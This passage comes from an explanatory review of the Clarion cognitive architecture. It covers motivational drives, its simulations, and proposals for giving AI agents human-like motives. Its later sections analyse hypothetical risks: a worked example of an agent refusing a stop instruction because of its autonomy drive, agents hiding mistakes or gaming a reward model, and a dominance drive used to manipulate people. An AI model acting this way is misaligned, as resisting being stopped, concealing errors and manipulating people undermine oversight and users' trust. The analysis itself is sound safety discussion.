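In *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, Brooks, Wilson and Sun applied the same curve to an air traffic control game. They modelled an experiment by Kanfer and Ackerman in which players earned 50 points for each landing and lost 100 for each crash. Some players aimed for 2,200 points, which the experimenters expected only 10% to reach, while the others just did their best. Players who had practised the keystrokes but not the rules did worse with the hard target than without it, whatever their ability.

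Brooks and colleagues suggest that players with little confidence became anxious and thought too explicitly about a task that people learn better implicitly. In the stereotyping study, anxiety instead did harm by reducing explicit control. An inverted U allows both explanations, because mild anxiety increases explicit control and strong anxiety reduces it. But this makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures the players' anxiety separately. The rising part of the stereotyping curve also adds less than three percentage points of control, so a large effect in the air traffic game would probably need a different curve.

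Confidence in one's ability to reach a goal is known as self-efficacy, and Sun, Bugrov and Dai devoted a separate Clarion model to it in 2025. In a 2022 paper on motivation and performance, the same three had proposed that the mind chooses how explicitly to think by weighing costs and benefits:

utility = explicitness × (benefit coefficient × value of the goal − cost coefficient)

A goal's value depends on how well it would satisfy the active drives. More explicit thought has a higher utility when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks; otherwise, habit does. On this account, people think harder about goals that serve their strongest drives.

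*A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024) uses this calculation to explain why exerting self-control might leave people with less of it afterwards. In a 2007 experiment by Schmeichel, participants who had to ignore distracting words while watching a video then scored slightly lower than the others on two memory tests (32.9 against 34.7, and 34.9 against 38.3). Gomez and Sun propose that the effort partly satisfies the achievement drive, which leaves less reason to keep trying. A well-known theory holds instead that self-control is a limited resource that people use up.

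In Gomez and Sun's model, the achievement drive starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.54 per unit of time for participants who ignore the words, but by 0.36 for the others. After one unit, the drive strengths are 0.16 and 0.34. Multiplying these by satisfaction values of 0.9 and 0.6 and subtracting a cost of 0.16 gives −0.02 and 0.04, so explicit thought is no longer worthwhile for the first group. The simulated memory scores were 31.8 against 35.1 and 33.5 against 38.0. The differences are in the same direction as in the human results, but Gomez and Sun had chosen a faster decline for the group that did worse. They also describe the differences as statistically insignificant in both people and agents, so there may be little to explain.

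Their other simulation is based on a stronger human effect. Friese and colleagues asked 85 people to choose five items from a selection of fruit and chocolate while remembering either one digit or eight. With one digit to remember, the number of chocolates people chose correlated 0.60 with their stated preferences and 0.12 with their implicit attitudes, which the experimenters measured through reaction times. With eight digits, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.45, so the choices of people with more to remember were more closely related to their implicit attitudes than to their stated preferences.

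Gomez and Sun gave their undistracted agents explicitness levels of 0.7 to 1.0 and their distracted agents levels of 0.4 to 0.6, and obtained correlations within 0.01 of the human ones. Correlations from two samples of 42 people would normally differ by more than that by chance, so the closeness of the match is only weak evidence for the model. The drives also contribute little to this result, because the modellers set the explicitness directly.

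### Drives and survival in a group

Sun and Fleischer (2012) studied how drives affect the survival of a population. They extended a 1998 simulation by Cecconi and Parisi in which groups either kept their food individually or shared it through a central store. The agents in the original simulation had very little psychology.

Up to 120 agents live on a grid of 200 × 200 squares. Every 40 cycles, the program restocks the grid to 2,400 items of food (3,600 in a benign world, 1,200 in a harsh one). Each item contains 50 units of energy. An agent starts with 60 units, uses one per cycle and lives for at most 350 cycles. If it reaches 120 units and the population is below its limit, it can produce a child, which receives 60 units and a copy of its parent's internal makeup, with a 10% chance of a minor mutation.

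An agent that picks up food can keep it all or give 20 units to the store. Agents with 10 units or less may receive 5 units per cycle from the store, which can help at most a tenth of the population at once. The researchers also varied how strictly the group detected and punished cheaters.

The agents have drives for food, reproduction and honor, which determine whether they look for food, reproduce or contribute to the store. Sun and Fleischer set the gain of each drive to either 0.5 or 1.0, which makes eight combinations. Agents generally lived longer when food had a higher gain than the other drives, and died sooner when food had a lower gain or honor a higher one. In the benign world, reducing the gain for honor helped agents survive. In the harsh world, the gains made little difference.

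Sun's interpretation is that everybody in a harsh world has to concentrate on food. This is plausible because hunger would raise the food drive whatever its gain. Alternatively, many agents may have died young regardless of their priorities. There was enough food in total, since even the harsh grid held 60,000 units after restocking and 120 agents use only 4,800 in 40 cycles, but agents presumably had difficulty reaching it. The simulation explores what would follow if agents had these drives, and isn't fitted to data on human lifespans.

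### What a good fit shows

A simulation that fits the data shows that the proposed mechanism could produce the behaviour. The fit is stronger evidence if the modellers could not easily have fitted a different result. The stereotyping experiment has eight average error rates, one for each combination of two groups, two kinds of face and two kinds of object. The modellers set at least eight numbers in the simulation: two for the honor drive, three for the control curve, two for the training proportions and one for the randomness of responses. Some of these came directly from the human estimates. With that much freedom, a close fit to the averages is weak evidence for the honor drive in particular. A drive for affiliation or recognition could have produced the same fit with the same numbers.

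Gomez and Sun avoid part of this problem by not claiming a quantitative fit. They say the exact values in their models are unimportant and the differences between conditions matter. This makes the models less fragile but also easier to support, since many theories would predict that tired or distracted people fall back on habit.

Comparing rival models on the same data is more informative. Bretz and Sun did this for moral judgment in 2018, using Clarion to compare two accounts. Sun's 2016 book also covers moral judgment, according to the contents listed by Barnes & Noble. Its data concern how physical force, intention and mental load affect people's judgments.

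The simulations of stereotyping, air traffic control and self-control all came after the experiments they explain, in some cases by more than fifteen years. None successfully predicted a new human result. Sun or his collaborators produced all the Clarion simulations described here. If Del Giudice is right that personality theorists have largely overlooked the architecture, few outsiders have had reason to test it.

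The stereotyping model predicts that slight social anxiety should reduce stereotyped errors, because its control curve rises before it falls. At a bias of 0.56, an increase in control from 0.58 to the peak of 0.61 would reduce the rate at which people mistake tools for guns after seeing a black face from about 23.5% to 22%. Researchers could test this prediction, but they would need many participants to detect so small a difference.

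## Building AI agents with human-like and understandable motives

Sun intends Clarion as a design for artificial agents as well as a model of people. In his 2018 chapter on autonomous agents, he argues that robots and programs need human-like motives of their own to act sensibly without instructions and to earn people's trust.

### From unpredictable surroundings to trust

The argument has five steps:

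1. In a complex and unpredictable environment, designers cannot specify in advance everything an agent should prefer.
2. To cope there, the agent must form preferences from its own internal needs.
3. Nobody can foresee every situation the agent will meet, but its basic needs stay stable, so other people can use them to predict what it will do.
4. During a long prehistory of surviving in groups, humans evolved a tendency to trust others whose motives resemble their own.
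5. An agent with human-like motives could therefore earn "real trust", which goes beyond the limited trust people place in a robot vacuum cleaner.

Suppose a household robot finds the kitchen flooded and the dog stranded on the table, and its designer wrote a rule for spilt milk but none for this situation. If the robot had drives to avoid danger and to care for others, it could still form a suitable goal, and a neighbour who knew about those drives could guess that it would try to rescue the dog.

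This example supports giving the robot general motives, but they don't have to be human ones. The robot might do equally well with needs to stay charged, stay dry and protect whatever its owner values. In his 2024 paper, Sun considers learning from external feedback as an alternative, but objects that it doesn't explain where the feedback would come from in the natural world. This objection is stronger for a probe on another planet than for a household robot, whose owner can provide feedback.

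An agent's behaviour is also only partly predictable, even when its motives are stable. In the earlier example of a hungry agent with friends nearby, somebody who knew every number in the model could have predicted its choice only 56% of the time. Agents can acquire secondary drives too, so their motives may change.

Sun's argument is weakest where it moves from understanding to trust. Two people who both want power over others may understand each other perfectly and still have good reason to be suspicious. Sun acknowledges that incompatible motives can cause social impasses, and treats predictability as only the beginning of trust, from which deeper, more emotional forms can grow. But the simulation in his chapter measures how long agents survive, not whether anyone trusts them. He leaves psychological tests of his ideas about motivation and trust to future work.

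In *Potential of full human–machine symbiosis through truly intelligent cognitive systems*, Sun (2017) applies the argument to machines that work as people's partners. People have a "theory of mind", an everyday ability to work out what others want and believe, and they could use it on a machine with similar motives. The machine could also understand people better. If it could appreciate a colleague's frustration, for example, it could help to find a solution.

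Sun also answers the objection that nobody could fully trust a machine because it has never lost a parent or had a heart attack. He replies that some young people haven't either, and that this is no reason to distrust them. His reply shows that trust doesn't require identical experiences, but not that similar motives are enough, because a young person also has a human body, a family, a reputation to lose and laws to obey.

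### Language models inside Clarion

The large language models in the 2025 version of Clarion are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text. Sun compares what they learn to human intuition and instinct, which also develop through repeated experience and are hard to explain. Different functions would use separate models, each fine-tuned (given extra training) for its job. The explicit top level would prompt these models in ordinary language and use their replies, an exchange Sun likens to an inner dialogue.

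The cycle from drives to goals, actions and rewards would stay the same. A fine-tuned model would activate the drives, and the metacognitive subsystem would still set a goal. After the agent acted, another language model or neural network would estimate how well the result satisfied the drives overall. This estimate would be the reward used to train the model that selects actions.

Sun illustrates the process with an agent in an unfamiliar house. Somebody asks it, "could you bring me a knife?" Neither its explicit rules nor its action model provides the knives' location, so the action-centered subsystem passes the question to the non-action-centered subsystem. The language model there suggests trying the kitchen. The agent goes to the kitchen, narrows the search in the same way and eventually brings the knife. It then receives an internal reward because reaching the goal satisfied drives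 such as achievement. If it had failed, a language model in the metacognitive subsystem could have reviewed the attempt and suggested what to do differently.

The paper contains a partial specification and illustrations like this one, but no experiment. Sun also leaves open what data would teach a language model to activate drives as a person would. The closest thing to a test is in his 2024 paper, where he describes asking a language model how to plant four trees at equal distances from one another. The model failed at first, but found the answer (one tree at each corner of a tetrahedron) when the prompt added that the task had a simple solution and asked for fewer than 30 words. This may show that explicit guidance helps a model reason, but the test involved no drives.

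Sun treats the earlier validation of Clarion as evidence for the new version. That evidence applies only partly, because the earlier simulations used the small networks and equations that language models would now replace.

Sun makes his claim about safety in a footnote, writing that human-like motivation "can enhance value alignment and mutual intelligibility with humans". This means that the system would act more in line with human values, and that people and the system would understand each other better. He makes the same claim in the main text of the 2024 paper, where he calls motives central to alignment and cites his study with Bretz on moral judgment. But that study did not test whether an artificial agent with drives would behave well.

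### Whether a designer could read the drives

"Mutual intelligibility" could mean at least three things. A designer might read the values of the agent's drives. A person who cannot see those values might predict what the agent will do because its motives resemble human ones. Or the agent might report its motives truthfully when asked. Sun does not separate these meanings, but an agent could meet one standard and fail the others. For example, a designer might see a high value for the recognition drive in an agent that tells its users it only wants to help.

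The original Clarion does well on the first standard. A designer can print the strength of every drive and calculate how much each one contributed to the choice of goal. The version with language models could print the same numbers, but it would be much harder to find out how a model produced them.

The drive strengths might also explain less of the agent's behaviour. The language model that selects actions would have habits from its training text that need not depend on the drives. An agent might flatter its users because flattery is common in that text, even when its recognition drive is close to zero.

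A module's name does not guarantee that it does anything. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an agent system, unrelated to Clarion, whose 25 modules had names such as "theory of mind" and "dopamine system". They traced what each module computed and found that the results from 18 of them never affected what the system did or returned. One of these, named "intrinsic motivation", chose an option using a handwritten formula and random noise, but the system never used the choice. Some faults were repairable, and fixing the planning module raised its success rate from 2.8% to 100%.

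A wider survey, *The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), checked the documentation of 59 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. The documentation of 25 projects referred to code files that were missing. Of the 186 missing files, 159 had never existed in the project's visible history. Only one project included tests that could prove its claims wrong. Soar, ACT-R and three other established projects had no missing files. The survey did not include Clarion.

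Clarion's drives have passed a basic test of this kind, because changing their gains in Sun and Fleischer's survival simulation changed how long agents lived. The new version would need a similar test, such as setting one drive to zero, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the agent's goals and actions change. Detailed records would help, and *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, which treats Clarion as a close precursor, proposes an explicit motivational state on top of software that keeps structured records of what the agent does.

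Drives can be easier to read than Clarion's. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, used language models to write a robot's drives as short formulas. One model questions the user until the request is clear, another turns the request into a list of desired results, and a third writes a formula for each result. If the user wants a red apple on the right side of a table, the formula is:

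drive strength = max(0, 0.5 − x)

Here x is the apple's position from left to right. The drive has a strength of 0.3 when the apple is at 0.2 and falls to 0 once the apple passes the middle. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it has a weakness, since an apple that had rolled off the right-hand edge would satisfy the drive too.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tried 15 vague requests for each of three tasks. Talking to the user made the robot's interpretation much more accurate, but 6 of the 15 sets of drives for stacking cylinders were still invalid. Ambiguous requests often led to different drives when the team ran the system again. A robot could ask the user another question when repeated runs produce different drives.

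### Whether people could predict the agent

Most users would never see the drive values, so they would have to rely on the agent's resemblance to people to understand its motives. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on this in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five language models, including the now-surpassed GPT-4o, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. They also asked 162 people about 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical human would be, and others how motivated a typical AI system would be.

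The models' ratings correlated 0.47 with what people expected of humans and 0.39 with what people expected of AI. For example, the models rated their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter as high, which participants expected of humans but not of AI.

This gives Sun some support, since people's ideas about human motivation predicted the ratings at least as well as their ideas about AI did. But a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the ratings. The ratings can also be a poor guide to action, because a language model cannot do some things on its own, such as volunteering at an animal shelter.

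Resemblance to humans can also mislead people. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics. People expect it to move as they do, but its joints let it stand up in ways no human could, so someone nearby may not anticipate what it will do.

Human-like drives could cause similar mistakes. Clarion's list of drives includes food and reproduction. In a robot, the food drive might become a need for electricity, and the reproduction drive might lead it to copy its own software. A user who expected the robot to act like a hungry person or a parent could predict its behaviour badly.

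People also don't need to share an agent's motives to predict it. As van Lier and colleagues point out, people live and work with animals that don't share their values. People anticipate what an animal may do from its body, its past behaviour and its surroundings. A rider can know that a sudden noise may make a horse bolt without feeling what the horse feels. Sun may be right that human-like motives would help people predict an agent, but they are not the only thing that would.

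### Whether the agent could report its motives

Clarion is least helpful for building agents that report their own motives truthfully. Its drives are implicit by design, so an agent that accurately models a person should sometimes be wrong about its own motives. The agent's goals are explicit, so it could say that it went to the kitchen to find a knife, but it would be less able to say whether it did so to help somebody or to win approval.

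In the 2025 specification, Sun has the agent extract explicit rules from its models for action and reasoning, partly so it can explain itself. He describes no such process for the drives. If someone asked the agent why it wanted to help, a language model might simply write a plausible answer.

Even so, the experiments by Nahum and colleagues suggest that self-reports can contain useful information. The models gave similar ratings when the researchers asked twice, with an average correlation of 0.88. In a separate session, when the models had to choose between two tasks, they were more likely to pick the one they had rated higher. Their ratings before a task also correlated 0.33 with the quality of their work, as judged by a language model.

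But one sentence in the prompt could change the ratings. Promising the models $1,000 for success raised their ratings, while telling them that effort would make no real difference lowered their ratings and made their work worse. Nahum and colleagues therefore found a link between the models' reports and their behaviour, but they do not claim that motivation exists as a state inside the models.

Clarion would allow a more direct test, in which a researcher sets the drives to known values, asks the agent what it wants and compares its answer with the settings. The researcher would have to hide the values from the model that writes the answer, because otherwise the test would only show that the model can repeat them.

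### Whether human-like motives are safer

People can understand an agent's motives and still have reason to fear them. Van Lier and colleagues warn that even if engineers could build machines capable of moral choice, the machines' values might not match human ones, especially if the machines were autonomous. Sun's list of drives gives a more specific reason for concern, because it includes dominance over others and autonomy from their control as well as fairness and nurturance. The next few objections are an analysis of Clarion's design, not published criticisms of it.

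Suppose somebody tells a Clarion agent to stop what it is doing. Its drives have strengths of 0.5 for deference, 0.4 for honor, 0.6 for autonomy and 0.4 for achievement. Stopping has a relevance of 0.9 to deference and 0.8 to honor, while carrying on has a relevance of 0.9 to autonomy and 0.7 to achievement. With these invented numbers, the goal strengths are:

- "Stop": 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.77
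- "Carry on": 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would refuse to stop about 62% of the time. Raising deference to 0.8 would increase the strength of "stop" to 1.04 and reduce the chance of refusal to 10%. But if Clarion's bonus for the current goal were set at 0.1, that chance would rise to 23%. Because Clarion chooses goals with some randomness, adjusting the drives can make refusal rare, but preventing it entirely would require a separate rule that overrides them.

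Another problem is that Clarion's reward measures the agent's satisfaction, not the user's. An agent may satisfy its desire to appear competent as well by hiding a mistake as by avoiding it, and reinforcement learning would then encourage hiding mistakes. In the new version, where a language model may estimate the satisfaction, the agent could also learn to produce results that this model overrates.

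Some of Sun's proposed uses would make bad motives more dangerous. In the 2017 paper, Sun suggests that human-like machines could monitor and regulate people's emotions and motivation to help them through difficult tasks. An agent with a strong dominance drive could use the same skills to manipulate people.

Sun's best reply is that an agent's motives must have a source. In the 2024 paper, he argues that without motives an AI system would act aimlessly or depend on built-in knowledge that works only in fairly simple circumstances. He could add that Clarion lets a designer adjust the motives, for example by removing dominance, weakening autonomy and strengthening fairness.

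This would make the agent safer but less like a person, and Sun's argument for trust depends on that likeness. However, an agent may not need the full set of human drives to earn trust. People trust guide dogs, whose motives overlap only partly with their own.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues built a robot that instead gets many of its motives from its user. Its designers also gave it a few needs, including one that makes it ask questions until it understands the request. In one test, it had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It consistently succeeded in three or four steps. An agent can therefore act purposefully without human social drives, at least in a simple setting.

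Such a robot would still depend on its user's intentions, which might be harmful, and would need somebody to ask. In the flooded kitchen, with nobody at home, it might have no drive to help the dog. Sun's case for built-in motives is strongest in situations like this, although designers could give the robot a need to protect animals without copying the rest of human motivation.
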